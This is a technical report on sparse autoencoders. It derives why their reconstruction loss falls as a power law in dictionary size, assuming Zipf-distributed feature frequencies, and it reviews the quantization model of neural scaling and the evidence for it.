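# Deriving sparse autoencoder loss power laws from Zipf-distributed feature frequencies

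## Sparse autoencoders, reconstruction loss and Zipf's law

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to rebuild the internal activity of a larger network from a few parts at a time. Interpretability researchers train SAEs to study what goes on inside neural networks, because many of the parts are recognisable. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes one part found in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others that respond to sarcasm or to errors in code.

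An SAE's reconstruction error falls roughly as a power law in its number of latents. One possible explanation is that the features in the larger network follow Zipf's law, as words in a language do, with a few very common features and a long tail of rare ones. If an SAE captures the common features first, the error at any size comes from the rare features it has not captured, and how steeply feature frequency falls along the tail determines how steeply the error falls as the SAE grows.

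### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation vector $x$. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and 2,304 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Researchers usually train an SAE on the vectors from a single layer, collected over many millions or billions of tokens.

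Single entries of the vector are hard to interpret. SAE research therefore rests on a hypothesis about directions: the network represents each meaningful concept as a direction in the space of activations, and the activation vector is the sum of whichever concepts are present. A unit of this assumed structure is a feature. In the simplest case, where every feature is a single direction,

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

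where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its size on the current token. For most features on most tokens $f_i$ is zero. The probability that it is not zero is the feature frequency $p_i$, and Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, assume that $p_i$ is far below 1 for every feature, so that each vector is a sum of only a small subset.

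A 768-dimensional space contains at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are almost perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions.

Nobody has an independent list of a language model's features to check this against. Researchers use SAEs to try to recover those features from the activation vectors alone.

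### How an SAE encodes and decodes

An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ corresponds to one latent. The encoder takes the dot product of the vector with each latent's row of weights, adds an offset, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. The classic choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent also has a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. These columns form the dictionary, and their number $N$ is the dictionary size, or width.

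Published dictionaries have from a few thousand to tens of millions of latents. Some latents die in training, meaning that they stop activating, so the nominal size can overstate how many are in use. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, with about 34 million latents, roughly 65% were dead. Better training methods can greatly reduce this share. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports 7% dead latents in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations.

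Templeton and colleagues, like many others, call the units of the SAE "features". Here, a feature is something in the activations, whether or not an SAE has found it, and a latent is a unit of the SAE. The distinction matters because the explanation from Zipf's law assumes that latents and features match one to one.

### Reconstruction error and training loss

The reconstruction error is the average squared distance $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ between the vector $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the baseline. Others report explained variance, which is one minus this normalized error, so an explained variance of 0.70 corresponds to an error of 0.30.

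If training minimised this error alone, nothing would keep the number of active latents small. The usual remedy is to add a charge for activity, the sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The sum of absolute activations is the L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers either fix the lengths of the decoder's columns or multiply each activation in the penalty by its column's length. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns to match.

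The literature uses "loss" for both the reconstruction error and the full loss, which adds the sparsity penalty, and the two have different floors. Michaud and colleagues illustrate this with a toy case in which a single feature always has size 1 when it is present. An SAE without a latent for this feature has a reconstruction error of 1 on those tokens and a penalty of 0. With a latent that reconstructs the feature perfectly, the reconstruction error drops to 0 but the penalty rises to $\lambda$. More latents bring no further gain, so the floor for this feature is $\lambda$ for the full loss and 0 for the reconstruction error.

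With an L1 penalty, the activation that minimises $(1-z)^2 + \lambda z$ is $z = 1-\lambda/2$, slightly below the feature's true size of 1. For $\lambda = 0.1$, the best latent fires at 0.95, leaving a reconstruction error of 0.0025 and a full loss of 0.0975. This shrinkage is a well-known side effect of L1 penalties and also occurs in real SAEs. When Gao and colleagues kept the choice of active latents in trained ReLU SAEs and re-optimised only their sizes, the sizes increased on average and the error fell.

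### Two ways of setting sparsity

Under a penalty, training determines the number of active latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports results for SAEs with 131,072 latents on the main activation stream of a small four-layer model. With $\lambda = 2$, an average of about 82 latents were active per token and the normalised error was 0.095. With $\lambda = 5$, the figures were 33 latents and 0.163, and with $\lambda = 10$ they were 9 latents and 0.255. The error can therefore vary widely at a fixed dictionary size, and Anthropic warns that losses computed with different penalty weights are not comparable. The number of active latents can also differ at a single penalty weight. Anthropic describes cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the error and the L1 term by under 1% but cut the number of active latents by 30%.

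Gao and colleagues instead fix the number of active latents. They use a TopK function for $\sigma$, which keeps the $k$ largest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. This makes the L1 penalty unnecessary, so the training loss is just the reconstruction error and there is no L1 shrinkage. The drawback is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, however simple or complicated it is. A variant called BatchTopK fixes only the average number of latents per token.

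Fixing $k$ is the cleaner design for a study of dictionary size, because differences in sparsity can easily outweigh the effect of width. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs on Meta's Llama-3.1 8B with two different gating functions. At a dictionary size of 32 thousand, the SAE with 32 active latents explained 0.680 of the variance, and the one with about 100 explained 0.763. This gap is larger than the gain from making the dictionary eight times as wide in the same study, although sparsity may not account for all of it because the gating functions also differ.

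### Power laws and slopes

Two quantities follow a power law when one varies as a fixed power of the other, $y = C x^{-a}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log y = \log C - a \log x,$$

which is a straight line with slope $-a$. The exponent can therefore be read off a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. It can also be read as a rate of return. With $a = 0.2$, every tenfold increase in $x$ multiplies $y$ by $10^{-0.2}$, or about 0.63, and this holds equally between a thousand and ten thousand and between a million and ten million.

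Zipf's law is a power law relating how often an item occurs to its frequency rank. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" makes up nearly 7% of all words, "of" about half that, and "and" a little under 3%. The word of rank $i$ has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/i$. In the general form, frequency is proportional to $i^{-s}$, where the exponent $s$ can take any value.

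For features, the convention throughout is to write the Zipf exponent as $s = 1+\alpha$:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the tail exponent. If a rank-frequency plot has a slope of $-1.2$, then $\alpha = 0.2$ and the thousandth feature is about 4,000 times rarer than the first.

The sum of the $p_i$ is the average number of features active on a token. If there are infinitely many features, this sum is finite only when $s > 1$, so it is useful to write $s = 1 + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the amount by which $s$ exceeds this threshold. The derivation also predicts $\alpha$ as the exponent of SAE loss against dictionary size.

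Authors define the exponent differently, and confusing their definitions can reverse a result. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, a study of a game-playing algorithm, Neumann and Gros (2024) use $\alpha$ for the whole Zipf exponent, so the loss in their formulas falls with exponent $\alpha - 1$. They measure values of $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1.0 for the frequency of board positions. In the convention used here, these correspond to tail exponents between $-0.2$ and 0, not 0.8 to 1.0.

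Michaud and colleagues make this slip in an appendix, although they define $\alpha$ through $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, as above. They rank the latents of two SAEs by firing frequency, measure slopes of $-0.74$ and $-0.57$, and conclude that $\alpha$ would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if latents and features matched one to one. By their definition, those slopes give $\alpha$ of $-0.26$ and $-0.43$. A negative $\alpha$ cannot describe an infinite list of features, and it does not predict a loss that falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

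Zipf's law can also cause confusion because it has a second form, which gives the number of items with each frequency $f$ instead of the frequency at each rank. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that a power law gives a straight line on log-log axes in both forms, but with different exponents. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) derives the relation between them. If the number of items with frequency $f$ falls as $f^{-b}$, then an item's rank $i$, which is the number of items at least as frequent, goes as $f^{1-b}$. Frequency therefore falls with rank as $i^{-1/(b-1)}$, so a Zipf exponent of 1.2 corresponds to $b \approx 1.83$. All frequency exponents given here are for the rank-frequency form.

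### How the error falls with dictionary size

The fact to be explained is that, with the number of active latents held fixed, the loss of an SAE falls roughly as a power of its dictionary size towards a floor. In symbols,

$$L(N,k) \approx A(k)\,N^{-a(k)} + B(k),$$

where $a(k)$ is the measured width exponent and $B(k)$ the loss floor, the error that would remain however large the dictionary became. Both depend on $k$.

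Koriagin and colleagues' results at an average of 32 active latents illustrate this. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the slope on log-log axes between each dictionary and the next smaller one.

| Dictionary size | Variance explained | Variance left over | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 thousand | 0.653 | 0.347 | |
| 32 thousand | 0.681 | 0.319 | −0.12 |
| 64 thousand | 0.703 | 0.297 | −0.10 |
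| 128 thousand | 0.720 | 0.280 | −0.08 |

A pure power law would have the same slope in every row. Here the line flattens, as expected if part of the leftover variance is a floor. Koriagin and colleagues' fit puts that floor at 0.24, and subtracting it steepens the overall slope to nearly $-0.5$. An exponent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the fit included a floor. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *The Geometric Wall* that a fit without a floor underestimates the exponent whenever a real floor is present.

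The evidence for the law is broad but uneven. Gao and colleagues established it on GPT-4 at a single layer, and only for $k$ well below the dimension of the activations, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that dimension. Zaher and colleagues extended the fits to 844 published SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, but most of those layers have SAEs of only two widths. Two widths are enough to measure a slope but not to test whether the curve is a power law, because any two points lie on a straight line. Only six layers had enough widths to estimate a floor.

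Gao and colleagues had expected no floor in the loss, because an arbitrarily large autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly, but their fits were substantially better with one. They tentatively attribute the floor to activations containing a mix of components with different amounts of structure, including some that may be pure noise. Their SAEs improved with width far more slowly on random Gaussian vectors, which have no features to find, than on the activations of GPT-2 small.

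## The original argument about language models

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the argument from Zipf's law to reconcile two observations about how language models improve with size. A model's average loss, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually comes next, falls smoothly as a power law in the number of parameters and in the amount of training data. Particular abilities, however, can appear abruptly once a model reaches a certain size. Michaud and colleagues suggest that networks learn many separate skills, each one abruptly, and that the smooth curve is an average over these jumps.

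### Three hypotheses

They call these skills quanta, by analogy with Max Planck's discrete packets of energy. A quantum might retrieve one fact, or continue a numbered sequence. The quantization model rests on three hypotheses:

1. Prediction breaks down into a countable set of quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its performance depends on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which gives them a natural order. A well-trained network learns them in that order, so its performance depends only on how many it has learned.
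3. The frequencies with which prediction uses the quanta follow a power law.

The second hypothesis orders quanta by usefulness, while the third concerns how often they are used. The basic derivation assumes that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the samples that use it. Under this assumption, ordering quanta by usefulness is the same as ordering them by frequency.

### From frequencies to a loss curve

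Let $p_i$ be the probability that a randomly chosen sample uses the $i$-th most common quantum. A sample here is one token to predict, together with the text before it. The third hypothesis gives

$$p_i = \frac{i^{-(1+\alpha)}}{\zeta(1+\alpha)}, \qquad \zeta(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} i^{-s}.$$

The zeta function in the denominator is a constant that makes the frequencies sum to 1.

Suppose the average loss on samples that use a given quantum is $b$ before the network learns it and $a$ afterwards, with the same $a$ and $b$ for every quantum. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has an expected loss of

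$$L_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a\,p_i + \sum_{i=n+1}^{\infty} b\,p_i = a + (b-a)\sum_{i=n+1}^{\infty} p_i.$$

The second form follows because the frequencies sum to 1. Every sample costs at least $a$, and those that need a missing quantum cost an extra $b-a$. All that remains is to add up the frequencies in the tail, and an integral approximates that sum:

$$\sum_{i=n+1}^{\infty} i^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \int_n^{\infty} x^{-(1+\alpha)}\,dx = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

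The true sum lies between this integral and the same integral started at $n+1$. For $\alpha = 0.4$ and $n = 1{,}000$ the two differ by only 0.04%. Putting the constants back gives

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(1+\alpha)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

The loss falls towards a floor of $a$ as a power law with exponent $\alpha$. This exponent is one less than the Zipf exponent because the loss depends on the total frequency of the missing quanta, and integrating a power law raises its power by one, here from $-(\alpha+1)$ to $-\alpha$. With $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, the formula gives a loss of about 0.128 after 100 quanta, 0.051 after 1,000 and 0.020 after 10,000.

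### One quantum per sample

The frequencies sum to 1 only because the derivation treats each sample as depending on at most one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such samples monogenic, after traits like cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene. Monogenic samples fall into groups, one for each quantum, and $p_i$ is the share of samples in group $i$. The loss on any sample is then either $a$ or $b$.

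If a token drew on several quanta, it would belong to several groups. The frequencies could then sum to more than 1, and the derivation would need a rule for the loss on a token when the network has learned only some of its quanta. Michaud and colleagues call such samples polygenic and suspect that most tokens in natural language are of this kind.

### From quanta to parameters and data

Nobody can count a language model's quanta directly, so the prediction must use a measurable quantity, here the number of parameters. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters $C$, a network with $P$ parameters can hold about $P/C$ quanta, and its loss above the floor falls as $P^{-\alpha}$, with the same exponent as before.

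The exponent for training data is different. Suppose a network needs $\tau$ examples of a quantum to learn it. A training set of $D$ samples contains about $Dp_i$ examples of quantum $i$, so the network can learn quanta up to the rank $n$ at which $Dp_n = \tau$. This rank grows as $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss above the floor falls as $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. For $\alpha = 0.4$, the data exponent is about 0.29.

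The data exponent had appeared two years earlier. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a learner that memorises labelled items and fails only on items it has never seen. Its expected error after $D$ examples is

$$\sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^D,$$

which is the chance that the next item is $i$ and that $i$ was absent from the training data. Items much more common than $1/D$ have almost certainly appeared already, so the error comes from the rarer ones. With Zipf frequencies, this gives the exponent $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, as in the quantization model. A 2026 review, *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, treats the two as the same result. Hutter's learner has unlimited memory, however, so his model gives no law for network size. Michaud and colleagues added that part, and it is the part that matters for the width of an SAE.

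Hutter also considered frequencies that don't follow Zipf's law. If a finite number of items are equally common, the error falls exponentially. If frequency falls exponentially with rank, the error falls as $1/D$, much faster than the losses of real networks. For the finite vocabulary of a book, the error approximately followed a power law at first, then fell faster as the learner ran out of new words.

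### A test with known quanta

To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset called multitask sparse parity, in which they knew the quanta in advance. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is a 1, and its position selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has three fixed positions among the last 100 bits, and its answer is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The researchers drew the subtasks with Zipf frequencies, using $\alpha = 0.4$ for the main results, and trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons.

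On each subtask the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. As the researchers added neurons or data, the networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency.

The measured exponents matched the theory less well. When Michaud and colleagues varied $\alpha$, the parameter exponent was below $\alpha$ for small values of $\alpha$ and above it for large ones. They suggest that extra neurons may make a network easier to train as well as increasing its capacity. The exponent for training steps, which should also be $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, was about 0.45 at $\alpha = 0.4$ instead of 0.29. One reason is that the time needed to learn a subtask grew as $p_i^{-0.81}$ instead of $p_i^{-1}$, so the networks learned rare subtasks faster than the theory assumes. That alone would raise the exponent only to about 0.35.

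The list stops at 500 subtasks, which probably contributes too, as in Hutter's book. With no tail beyond rank 500, the formula's loss would fall with a slope of about $-0.74$ on log-log axes between 50 and 100 learned subtasks, far steeper than $-0.4$. But the cutoff cannot explain the parameter exponents that were too low.

Michaud and colleagues built the Zipf law into this dataset, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can produce a power law but not that it does so in language. The subtasks were also equally complex. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, derive a learning time proportional to a quantum's difficulty, which depends on what the network has already learned, divided by its frequency. In their own experiment with 64 parity tasks of equal complexity, the rank correlation between a task's frequency and its learning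 time was $-0.80$.

AlphaZero, the game-playing algorithm studied by Neumann and Gros, has its lowest loss on the most common board positions, even though conventional search programs need the most time to evaluate them. This is consistent with learning in order of frequency. But the loss rises smoothly as positions become rarer, whereas the quantization model predicts a step from learned to unlearned. Neumann and Gros think this is probably because board positions are not independent quanta.

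### A test on real language models

For language, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI. They measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for seven models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The losses of the six smallest models fit a power law with an exponent of 0.083. They excluded the largest model from the fit because it was off the trend.

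An exponent this small implies a very heavy tail. If the quantization model is right, halving the loss above the floor takes about 4,000 times as many quanta, and a network that had learned the million most common quanta would still lack the one it needs on about 30% of tokens.

The exponent also implies a slope of $-1.083$ for the frequency of quanta against their rank. To check this, Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta inside a trained model. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a probability above 90% and computed the gradient of the loss for each one, which gives the direction in which training would change the parameters. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model may be using the same internal mechanism for both. Grouping the tokens by gradient similarity produced many coherent clusters, including one of tokens that continue a sequence of numbers.

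If each cluster is a quantum, its size estimates how often the model uses that quantum. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the sizes fell with a slope of about $-1.24$, compared with the predicted $-1.08$. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and regard the two slopes as compatible. The method was also inaccurate on multitask sparse parity, where it gave a slope of about $-1.1$ when the true slope was $-1.4$.

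This is weak support. The theory depends on $\alpha$, the amount by which the slope exceeds 1, and an uncertainty of 0.2 around a slope of 1.24 allows any $\alpha$ from 0.04 to 0.44. The clusters also come only from tokens that a very small model already predicts well, while the loss exponent depends on the rarer quanta that larger models learn. Michaud and colleagues looked for further support by comparing published scaling exponents for parameters with those for data, but found the results too messy to settle the matter.

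### Doubts about discreteness and independence

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. In the Pythia experiments, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. That fits the theory if most tokens are polygenic, but it also fits a simpler picture in which learning is gradual and there are no quanta. Even the sudden drops could be noise, since the experiment had only one training run at each size.

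The losses on individual tokens also do not fall into two groups, unlike those on the parity tasks. Most are close to zero, but the average is dominated by tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model gave probabilities between about 3% and 0.1%.

They also question the assumption that quanta are independent, so that a network can learn any of them at any time, because real skills may build on one another. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked how nine language models performed on 91 simple tasks during training. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. The combined tasks mostly emerged after their components, and tasks emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

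The loss can still follow a power law when skills, or quanta, depend on one another. Minniti and colleagues consider quanta arranged in layers, where deeper layers hold more quanta but prediction uses each of them less often. If the number of quanta and their frequency change with depth at suitably matched rates, the frequencies again follow Zipf's law and the loss again falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. The argument assumes this match between the rates, which nobody has measured for language.

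The model remains in use despite these doubts. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) builds on it to explain why a more expressive type of network should improve faster with scale, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adapts it to training runs that must repeat a limited supply of text.

### From language models to SAEs

In their later study of SAEs, Michaud and colleagues point out that the same argument applies with features in place of quanta. Some of the original difficulties are smaller for SAEs. An SAE's capacity is a known number of latents, so if each feature needs exactly one, there is no unknown capacity $C$ per quantum. For features that can use more than one latent, they adapt a capacity-allocation model by Ari Brill. But activation vectors are not monogenic, since each contains several features at once, so the argument works only if the total error is the sum of the errors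 from individual features.

| In the quantization model | In the SAE argument |
|---|---|
| Quantum | Feature |
| Frequency with which prediction uses a quantum | Feature frequency $p_i$ |
| Network capacity, in parameters | Number of latents $N$ |
| Number of quanta learned, $n$ | Number of features captured |
| Prediction loss | Reconstruction loss |
| At most one quantum per sample | Several features per activation vector, with errors that add |

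## The derivation for sparse autoencoders, step by step

An activation vector usually contains several features, so we need a rule for combining their errors before we can add up the frequencies of the missing features. In their 2025 study of SAE scaling, Michaud and colleagues derive this rule from assumptions about how latents relate to features. Under these assumptions, training an SAE reduces to dividing $N$ latents among the features. The paper does not number its assumptions; the numbers below are only for reference.

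### From one vector to a sum over features

*Premise 1 (sparse sum).* An activation vector is a sum of features, each of which is active on only a small fraction of tokens.

A feature may occupy several dimensions, so the sum takes a more general form than before:

$$x = \sum_i U_i f_i.$$

The columns of $U_i$ span the subspace of feature $i$, and $f_i$ lists the feature's coordinates in that subspace, which are all zero when the feature is absent. For a one-dimensional feature, $U_i$ is the single direction $d_i$ and $f_i$ is a single number.

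The next three premises tie the latents to the features.

*Premise 2 (dedicated latents).* Each latent belongs to one feature and is active only when that feature is active.

*Premise 3 (matching directions).* The direction that a latent adds to the reconstruction lies in the subspace of its own feature.

*Premise 4 (orthogonality).* The subspaces of different features are perpendicular.

Since every latent belongs to one feature, the reconstruction splits into parts, $\hat{x} = \sum_i \hat{x}_i$, where $\hat{x}_i$ is the contribution of the latents that belong to feature $i$. (The derivation leaves out the decoder's constant offset.) The error is then a sum of pieces $U_i f_i - \hat{x}_i$, each in the subspace of its own feature. These subspaces are perpendicular, so Pythagoras' theorem applies:

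$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 = \sum_i \|U_i f_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2.$$

Suppose a token has two active features, both of size 1, and the SAE has a perfect latent for only one of them. The squared error is 1. If the SAE has a latent for neither, the error is 2. Without premise 4, the squared error would include cross terms, and the error added by missing one feature would depend on which others were missing.

The sparsity penalty splits in the same way because it is already a sum over latents. This holds for both the L1 penalty and the L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each active latent. A feature that is absent from a token adds nothing to either part of the loss, since it doesn't need to be reconstructed and its latents are inactive.

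Now let $n_i$ be the number of latents that belong to feature $i$, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the lowest average loss that $n_i$ latents can achieve on this feature, counting only the tokens where it is active. This is the per-feature loss curve. The feature is active with probability $p_i$, so averaging over all tokens gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

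This additive loss formula does not require features to occur independently, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. However, features that nearly always appear together may make premise 2 less plausible, since a single latent could represent both.

### Where the premises are already strained

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features are not orthogonal and that real latents are not always dedicated to one feature, but they accept the premises "for the sake of expedience". Premise 4 conflicts with the superposition hypothesis, in which features are only almost orthogonal. Premise 2 can fail when one feature is a special case of another. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that under an L1 penalty, no optimal latent is active only when another latent is active. An optimal SAE therefore cannot have one latent for base64 text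 and a separate one for letters within that text.

The additive formula also requires each latent to respond to its own feature the same way whichever other features are present. A latent does so if its encoder weights lie in its feature's subspace, because the other features then contribute nothing to the dot product.

This fails under a TopK function, which allows only $k$ latents to be active on each token. When more than $k$ captured features are active, some are left out of the reconstruction. The paper covers only L0 and L1 penalties, but the effect of TopK is easy to calculate if the other premises hold and every feature has size 1. If exactly 50 features were active on every token and $k$ were 32, at least 18 of the 50 would not be reconstructed, however many latents the dictionary contained, so the error would be at least 36%. The formula therefore applies to TopK SAEs only when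 $k$ is large enough to cover the active captured features on nearly every token.

### Dividing the latents among the features

The loss now depends only on the numbers $n_i$, and the remaining task is to find the best ones.

*Premise 5 (optimal allocation).* The trained SAE divides its latents among the features in the way that minimises the total loss.

Gradient descent does not guarantee this. The dead latents in many large SAEs, for instance, are latents that could have gone to further features.

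In the simplest case, which Michaud and colleagues call discrete features, they assume that each feature has one dimension and always has size 1 when active. Either assumption can fail while the other holds.

*Premise 6 (one latent per feature).* A single latent captures a feature completely, and further latents on the same feature bring no gain.

*Premise 7 (equal importance).* Missing a feature costs the same, whichever feature it is, on every token where it is active.

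Together they fix the per-feature loss curve. As in the earlier example of a single feature, the loss is 1 without a latent and $\lambda$ with one:

$$L(0) = 1, \qquad L(n) = \lambda \quad \text{for } n \geq 1.$$

This is exact for the L0 penalty. For L1, shrinkage lowers the minimum slightly, to $\lambda - \lambda^2/4$. The difference changes the constants that follow but not the exponent.

Suppose $\lambda < 1$, so that a latent can lower the loss despite its penalty. The first latent assigned to feature $i$ lowers the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, and a second doesn't lower it further. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the $N$ latents represent the $N$ most common features, one each.

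In a small example, two latents are available for three features with frequencies of 10%, 5% and 1%, and $\lambda = 0.1$. Without latents, the loss is $0.10 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.16$. Giving one latent to each of the two most common features lowers it to $0.1 \times 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.025$. Giving both latents to the most common feature leaves a loss of $0.1 \times 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.07$, and covering the first and third features leaves $0.1 \times 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.061$.

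Given the additive formula, frequency order therefore follows from premises 5, 6 and 7: an SAE with $N$ latents captures the $N$ most frequent features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a related result without requiring orthogonal features or a perfectly optimal SAE. If features differ in size, the SAE captures them in order of importance weight instead of frequency. If a common feature has several dimensions, a second or third latent for it may reduce the loss more than the first latent for a rare feature.

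### Adding up the tail

The last premise supplies the power law.

*Premise 8 (Zipf's law).* Feature frequency falls with rank as $p_i = c\,i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, with $\alpha > 0$ and no last feature.

Zipf-distributed feature frequencies are a common modelling choice, but nobody has directly measured whether a language model's features follow this distribution. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data with known features, draws firing probabilities from a Zipf law by default, on the grounds that concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws.

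The constant $c$ is the frequency of the most common feature, since $p_1 = c$. Write $S = \sum_i p_i$ for the expected number of active features on a token. An SAE without latents misses all of them, and its loss is $S$. With one latent on each of the $N$ commonest features, the loss is

$$L(N) = \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i + \sum_{i=N+1}^{\infty} p_i = \lambda S + (1-\lambda)\sum_{i=N+1}^{\infty} p_i.$$

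The second form follows by charging $\lambda$ for every active feature, captured or not, and then adding the extra $1-\lambda$ for those the SAE misses. Replacing the tail sum with the same integral as in the quantization model gives

$$L(N) \approx \lambda S + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{c}{\alpha}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Michaud and colleagues derive the exponent in fewer steps. They integrate the savings $p_i(1-\lambda)$ from the first latent to the $N$-th and state the result as $\mathcal{L}(N) \propto N^{-\alpha}$. Strictly, that integral is the loss already removed, while the power law describes the loss that can still be removed, which is the loss above $\lambda S$. The formula with its constants and all the numerical examples below were worked out for this report and are not in their paper.

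If a researcher fits an exponent to the full loss without subtracting the floor, the estimate will be too small. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss divided by $S$ falls from 0.122 at 1,000 latents to 0.107 at 10,000, so a straight line through these two points on log-log axes has a slope of about $-0.06$. Subtracting the floor of 0.1 before fitting recovers the true exponent of 0.5.

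The reconstruction error has almost no such floor. It falls towards zero under an L0 penalty and, because of shrinkage, towards 0.25% of the starting loss under an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$. This derivation therefore doesn't explain the much higher floors that researchers fit to the reconstruction error of real SAEs.

### Several features at once

In the quantization model, Michaud and colleagues assumed that each sample depends on at most one quantum, which made the frequencies sum to 1 and fixed the constant at $c = 1/\zeta(1+\alpha)$. Here the frequencies sum to $S$, so $c = S/\zeta(1+\alpha)$, and

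$$L(N) \approx S\left[\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{\alpha\,\zeta(1+\alpha)}\,N^{-\alpha}\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the earlier formula for language models with $a = \lambda$ and $b = 1$. Having many features active at once multiplies the whole curve by $S$ without changing its shape. The SAE argument relies on premises 2 to 4, which make the errors of simultaneous features add, so it does not need each sample to depend on a single unit.

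The same tail sum appears in a different kind of network. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained small networks to compress a long list of features into $m$ dimensions and then reconstruct it. Several features could be active in one input, each with a random size between 0 and 2. Under strong weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training, the networks represented the most frequent features and ignored the rest. Their loss closely matched 4/3 times the total frequency of the ignored features, where 4/3 is the mean squared size of an active feature. In the runs where the networks came closest to representing exactly the $m$ most frequent features, the loss fell with an exponent near the Zipf exponent minus one. The average number of active features did not affect the scaling.

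Capacity in these experiments is the number of dimensions, not latents, so they test the arithmetic of the tail but not the behaviour of SAEs. The results also depend strongly on orthogonality. When the training settings encouraged the networks to represent all features in overlapping directions, the loss fell roughly as $1/m$ for a wide range of frequency distributions.

### The most common features

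Premise 8 puts a limit on $S$ that real SAEs exceed. No feature can be active on more than 100% of tokens, so $c$ is at most 1 and $S$ is at most $\zeta(1+\alpha)$, which is about 2.6 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 6.1 for $\alpha = 0.18$. But with dedicated latents and one latent per feature, $S$ must be at least the number of active latents per token, which is often in the dozens for SAEs.

The two are compatible if the frequency curve is flatter among the most common features than a pure Zipf law allows. One way to flatten it is to shift the ranks:

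$$p_i = C\,(i+q)^{-(1+\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha = 0.18$, the shift is $q \approx 146$, and the most common feature is active on 10% of tokens, then about 82 features are active per token on average. For $N$ far above $q$, the loss still falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. At $N = 16{,}000$ latents, the local slope differs from $-\alpha$ by less than 1%.

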